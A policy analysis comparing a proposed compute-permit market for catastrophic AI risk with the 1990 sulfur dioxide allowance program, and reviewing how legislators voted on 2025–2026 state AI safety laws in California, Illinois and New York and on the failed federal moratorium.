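The SO2 program began with 110 power plants, but only a few companies can do the largest AI training runs, and each does one or two a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). With so few sales, the permit price would be a poor measure of the cost of reducing risk, and one large company could move it.

Utilities in 1990 mostly served separate territories, so a utility could sell allowances to another without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, so one might refuse to sell permits at any reasonable price, or buy permits it didn't need in order to hold back a rival. Utilities had feared hoarding too. An auction like the one Congress added in 1990 would help new developers get permits, but it would not stop the richest company from outbidding them. Christoph's list of the scheme's weaknesses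 does not include the small number of traders. Plan A has less of this problem because its permits would cover every company that builds chips or robots.

AI developers also lack an equivalent of low-sulfur coal or the scrubber. They can use less compute, and they know some precautions, such as monitoring models closely or withdrawing one that misbehaves, but nobody can say that a given precaution removes 90 percent of the danger. The SO2 market helped companies find the cheapest of several proven methods. AI developers first need research to find out which methods work, and a permit price may encourage that research only if evaluators can tell whether a method works.

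Christoph worries that developers would split a large training run into pieces that each fall below the threshold. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that taxes that start at a certain model size invite companies to restructure around the cutoff. One answer is to apply rules to large AI developers instead of to particular models, as a proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would do. A permit scheme built that way could count everything a company trains.

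Monitoring is harder to judge. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors would be enough within one country but wants verification built into the hardware for international agreements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 such mechanisms and notes that engineers have hardly examined the ones that policy proposals rely on. Sastry and Heim (2024), who favor governing AI through compute, warn that badly designed monitoring could threaten privacy and concentrate power. An auditor checking compute may see a company's research and its customers' data, whereas a smokestack monitor recorded only emissions.

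### A limit or a price

Even with a good unit to count, regulators would have to choose between capping it and taxing it. *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, showed how to choose. A tax and a cap could produce the same result if the regulator knew exactly what cleanup would cost companies, but the results differ when the regulator misjudges that cost.

Whether a tax or a limit is better depends on how fast the cost of one more unit of cleanup rises as companies do more (*c*) and how fast its benefit falls (*b*). If the regulator's error about cost has variance σ², the expected advantage of a tax over a limit is σ²(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²), so a tax is better when *c* is greater than *b*, and a limit is better when *b* is greater.

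For example, if each unit of cleanup costs $100 more than the regulator expected, the ideal amount of cleanup is 100/(*b* + *c*) units lower than planned. Companies still do the planned amount under a limit, but they do 100/*c* units less under a tax. In either case, the loss is half of (*b* + *c*) times the square of the difference between the actual and ideal amounts.

| Slopes | Ideal reduction in cleanup | Reduction under a tax | Loss under a tax | Loss under a limit |
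|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 20, *b* = 5 | 4 units | 5 units | $12.50 | $200 |
| *c* = 5, *b* = 20 | 4 units | 20 units | $3,200 | $200 |

By this test SO2 was a better candidate for a tax. Each ton probably did about as much damage as the next, so *b* was small, while the "elbow" in the cost curve suggested that *c* was large. But the cap had other advantages, including free allowances that politicians could hand out.

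Catastrophic AI risk may look more like the second row. If the danger jumps once models pass some level of ability, the last bit of restraint before that level is worth far more than the first, and it would be a disaster if companies chose to pay a tax instead of holding back. Robert Stavins later showed that the case for a limit over a tax is also stronger when the costs and benefits of cleanup tend to be high at the same time. This seems likely for AI, since developers will least want to slow down when their models are improving fastest, which may be when slowing down matters most. According to Gan, taxes also fall short when developers disagree about the risk.

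But nobody knows where the jump is, or whether there is one. A limit set too high would fail to prevent it, and one set far too low would block a lot of useful research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines the two instruments. It recommends a hard cap on the compute that companies use for research and development, a tax that rises with use below the cap, and a separate cap on any single training run. The tax would discourage research compute at levels where the danger may be growing gradually, and the caps would stop companies from paying the tax and continuing past the point where the danger might jump.

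A tax on compute also goes out of date as algorithms improve. *Position* (2026), which favors taxing the text that models produce, points out that a company could halve its compute tax by generating the same text with half the operations. That paper is about lost jobs and tax revenue, but a more efficient algorithm could also lower the tax on a dangerous model without making it any less dangerous.

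### When one accident is enough

If one utility emitted an extra 1,000 tons of SO2 and another emitted 1,000 fewer, the total harm changed little. The risks of AI catastrophe from different developers also add up. If one company's monthly chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 2 percent to 1 percent while another's rises from 1 percent to 2 percent, the total risk is the same. Critics object that one developer's caution cannot make up for another's disaster. This is true once a disaster has happened, but a market would trade estimated risk beforehand, so it would make sense in principle if the estimates were good.

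The stronger version of the objection is about who would buy the permits. Permits go to whoever will pay the most. Among power plants, that was the plant that found it most expensive to clean up, but among AI developers it might be the one most determined to win a race. Christoph's multiplier would make that company's run more expensive without stopping it. For power plants, older limits on local air pollution stayed in force, which partly restricted what a plant could emit by buying permits.

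Christoph also describes permits as one layer alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. Regulators could similarly combine the market with a minimum safety standard for every developer. If that standard were strict enough to prevent a catastrophe by itself, though, permits would add little safety, and the main arguments for them would be cost and any political support they could attract.

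## How the parties have responded to AI risk remedies

The AI safety laws that California, New York and Illinois had adopted by the autumn of 2026 rely on published safety plans, incident reports and audits. None of them lets companies trade permits, so the votes on them can't show whether a compute market would attract Republicans, but they do show how legislators reacted to private certification, protection from lawsuits and mandatory audits. The closest thing to a test of whether a remedy's form affects its support is a California bill that changed form twice before it passed, while opposition in the state Senate faded.

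### SB 813 and its liability shield

Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 813 in February 2025. Plural Policy's *SB 813* summarizes a draft under which the attorney general would have approved private organizations, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury or property damage would have had a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care if its model was certified at the time, meaning the court would have assumed the company had been careful until the person suing proved otherwise. The plan resembled Hadfield and Clark's competing private regulators, combined with the kind of legal protection Ball proposed.

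The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10 to 0 in April 2025, with Suzette Valladares, a Republican, voting in favor. The Appropriations Committee then held it, and it went no further that year.

McNerney rewrote the bill in January 2026. The new draft created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Two Republicans, Kelly Seyarto and Megan Dahle, cast the only votes against it in the Appropriations Committee. The full Senate passed it 31 to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

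The law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has neither the commission nor the presumption. By January 2028, the existing Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. These organizations need technical staff and independence from the companies they assess, and their fees cannot depend on the result. Companies don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

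Suppose an assessor approves a model that later helps someone cause $200 million of damage. Under the 2025 draft, the court would have presumed that the developer had been careful, which would have put the victims at a disadvantage from the start. Under the enacted law, the developer can offer the audit as evidence, which the court weighs with everything else. Developers therefore benefit much less from being audited.

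The Senate passed the final version 39 to 0 according to LegiScan's roll call, or 37 to 0 according to the bill's official history. Plural Policy lists 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans in the chamber, so at least seven Republicans voted yes. The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6.

Seven senators opposed the January draft and none opposed the August one. Between the drafts, the bill lost its most market-like feature, a legal advantage that developers could earn by paying for certification, so the shift doesn't show that market remedies win over opponents, as their advocates hope. The bill also lost the new commission, which left less to object to for senators who disliked new agencies or their cost.

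Events may also have changed some votes. METR published its report on the Hugging Face break-in four days before the final vote, and McNerney cited that week's news when Newsom signed the bill, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office. Republicans also had too few votes to stop the bill, so they gave up little by voting yes.

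### A registry before there is anything to audit

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit, which SB 813 defines as an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest, and the agency can remove those who break the rules.

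This is a conventional licensing rule for the people who do the checking. An earlier version, which would have started in 2027, passed the Assembly easily in June 2025, by 62 votes to 4, according to Plural Policy's *AB 1405*. The Senate Appropriations Committee then held it for a year.

Business groups were less supportive. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, wrote that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' conduct and enough resources. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce declared "strong opposition" to the bill as drafted, arguing that a registry without clear standards would spread poor audits. Legislative staff replied that several firms already sold AI audits, largely because New York City had passed a law in 2021 requiring them for hiring software. They also cited a survey by KPMG, which sells audits, in which 91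 percent of business leaders considered regular audits the most effective way to keep AI use ethical.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI With New* (2026). The law covers every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its heavier duties, including the audits, apply only to those that took in more than $500 million the year before.

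From January 2028, each of these larger companies must write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor every year. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material chance of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take nothing away. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted report. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

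The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the plan the developer wrote for itself. A developer with an undemanding plan could therefore pass every year. This makes the audit much weaker than the AI Futures Project's monthly risk limit, under which outside assessors would judge the danger directly.

The Illinois House passed the state's AI accountability bill 110 to 0 and the Senate passed it 52 to 5 (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Democrats held 78 seats in the House and 40 in the Senate, so at least 32 Republican representatives and 12 Republican senators voted for compulsory audits. Lawmakers had amended the bill to address concerns from Senate Republicans and others, clarifying auditors' qualifications, what an audit should include and how to protect company secrets. They also delayed the audits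 by a year and stated that private citizens could not sue under the law.

The table compares the votes in the two states.

| Bill | Remedy | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, January 2026 draft | New state commission oversees private assessors | Senate 31–7 |
| SB 813, as enacted | Existing agency approves assessors, and companies may ignore them | Assembly 67–6, Senate 39–0 |
| AB 1405, 2025 draft | State registry of auditors | Assembly 62–4 |
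| SB 315 | Yearly audits that large developers must undergo | House 110–0, Senate 52–5 |

Illinois's compulsory law drew 5 no votes out of 167, and California's voluntary one drew 6 out of 112. Republicans in these two legislatures do not seem to have needed a market, or even a voluntary scheme, to support action on AI risk. But none of the leading developers are based in Illinois, so its legislators were imposing costs on companies elsewhere. Vermont's senators were in the same position on acid rain, because their state's power plants emitted almost no sulfur.

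### New York, and the fate of liability

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. The act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours (California allows 15 days), but it does not require audits.

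The three states' laws set nearly identical thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, had warned that states might count training compute differently, so that a model could be covered in one state but not in another. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper shortly before joining the Trump administration's science office. He and Ketan Ramakrishnan preferred to regulate companies by size, perhaps measured by yearly research spending. The states' $500 million revenue test partly follows that approach.

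Liability proposals have had less success. In 2024 California's Democratic legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and damage above $500 million, and let the attorney general seek money from those who failed to do so. Newsom vetoed it. Of the remedies California has considered, this came closest to putting a price on harm, and the dispute over it was largely among Democrats. California has also declined to reduce developers' exposure to lawsuits, since McNerney's bill lost its liability shield.

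Republicans have also considered prescriptive rules. In early 2025 the Republican-controlled Texas legislature considered HB 1709, a bill to regulate AI according to its use. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulating AI by use is often more burdensome than regulating models.

### States against Washington

The largest vote on AI policy in Congress concerned who may regulate AI, not how to regulate it. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten it to five years and add exceptions, including for laws that protect children and performers. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from the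 bill.

The sponsors had changed the moratorium from a prohibition to a financial incentive, much as market advocates recommend, but it still failed. Senators agreed less than the vote count suggests, because some who had supported the idea, including Cruz, voted to drop it once the compromise collapsed. The important division was among Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to the ban, while the White House and many Republicans in Congress wanted one national policy. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

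His administration has preferred voluntary remedies for the companies. In June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models. On September 29 he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls and an outside auditor but has no legal force, according to the Associated Press.

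The accord and the Illinois law both call for outside auditors. In Illinois the attorney general can go to court against a company that ignores this remedy, but nobody can do so under the accord. Republicans in the White House and the Illinois legislature disagree about whether rules should be binding or voluntary, so the division isn't simply between the parties.

Illinois lets a developer satisfy its law by following a federal rule instead, if the state's emergency management agency finds the federal standard substantially equivalent. A voluntary federal program would therefore not displace the state's audits unless that agency agreed. The law firm Crowell & Moring concluded that the three states had essentially created a national framework without federal action (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026)).

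### What voters think

Voters in the two parties held similar views on AI in 2025. Gallup found that 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The Pew Research Center found that about half of each party was more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Republicans had more trust in the country to regulate AI well, perhaps because a Republican was president.

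These polls were taken before the accidents of 2026. Their questions covered only rules in general, so they can't show whether a Republican who wants safety rules would prefer audits, liability or permits. The acid rain bills of the 1980s also had broad public support, but they failed because of disputes over who would pay.

Van Boven and colleagues' carbon experiment suggests a way to test whether responses to an AI danger depend on the proposed remedy. Researchers could describe the same danger and cost to every participant, but randomly vary whether the remedy is liability, an audit, a license or a voluntary pledge. They would also have to vary which party proposes it, because the sponsor mattered more than the type of policy in the carbon study. Otherwise, people might guess the sponsor from the remedy and react to that guess.

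### Where the real disagreement lies

Legislators and lobbyists argued most about whether states should act at all, and also about liability and the quality of auditors. Whether a remedy was a market or a rule mattered little in these votes.

Rivalry with China is a more serious obstacle to strict limits. Opponents argue that slowing American companies would let Chinese ones catch up. The AI Futures Project replies that a domestic limit would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. That is true only to the extent that Chinese developers depend on American work, and the project would relax its risk limit if China sped up. Opponents of the carbon bill also cited China. Tradable permits did not resolve this objection, because the opponents disputed how strict the cap should be, and trading changes only who makes the cuts.

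Distrust of AI companies works against market-based remedies. Mary Edly-Allen, the Democrat who sponsored the Illinois bill in the Senate, compared AI to the "wild, wild West" and said lawmakers should not repeat the hands-off approach they had taken to social media. A legislator with this view has reason to prefer binding audits to a scheme that lets a rich company buy its way past a limit. Environmentalists made the same objection to sulfur allowances.

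### Do the largest companies gain?

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill throughout. Critics of AI regulation often suspect that leading companies welcome rules because smaller rivals will struggle to follow them.

The revenue threshold partly addresses this by exempting startups from yearly audits, although any company that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish a report before releasing it and disclose serious incidents. The audit requirement would weigh most on companies just over the revenue threshold. If an audit and its paperwork cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), a company earning $500 million would spend 1 percent of its revenue on them, and one earning $50 billion would spend 0.01 percent. Latham & Watkins also expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, and the richest companies can hire them early.

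A simpler reason for the companies' support may be that the cost is still modest. Latham & Watkins told developers that had already prepared for the California and New York laws to expect no significant new spending for more than a year. A company gives up little by endorsing a rule that requires little beyond what it already does, so the endorsement is weak evidence that it would accept a strict one.

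Other technology companies objected. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, opposed the audit requirement because it would ask private auditors for "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Skocpol observed that companies bargained over the carbon bill while their trade associations fought it. In Illinois, the companies publicly supported the bill and it passed, but a strict cap would give them more reason to leave the opposition to others.

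A permit market would probably increase the incumbents' advantage. If compute permits were given out free based on past use, as sulfur allowances were under the 1990 amendments, the leading AI developers would receive an asset worth billions of dollars, while their challengers would have to buy permits to enter. Selling all the permits would avoid this, but free allowances made the sulfur program easier for utilities to accept.

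### Who would be the miners?

The AI laws passed so far have produced no equivalent of West Virginia, because they cost a few companies modest sums and no region much. A binding cap on compute, however, would hurt places that build and host data centers, such as northern Virginia and parts of Texas, along with construction workers, chip makers and utilities that have built power plants for new customers. California, where most leading developers are based, would lose tax revenue and well-paid jobs. These states vote differently from one another, so opposition might cross party lines, as it did among the high-sulfur coal states.

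Byrd's miners stood to lose their jobs because of the clean air law, but many workers who fear for their jobs today blame AI itself, so a cap that slowed AI might protect them. Labor unions could then support controls, whereas the United Mine Workers fought for scrubbers and against any law that let utilities switch to different coal.

AI policy also has no equivalent of New England, a region that suffers most from other states' conduct. An AI catastrophe could strike anywhere, so no state has a special reason to push for prevention, and the benefits of a cap would be spread thinly across the country.

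Winning over the losers with extra permits would also be harder. The sulfur program covered thousands of generating units, so Congress could favor a senator's state by giving its units extra allowances. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers, so permits for training runs would give most senators nothing to win for their states. Permits for chips or data centers would reach many more states. A senator from Virginia could bargain for local data centers as Bob Graham did for Florida's utilities, but the companies that own them would still have their own reasons to want a looser cap.
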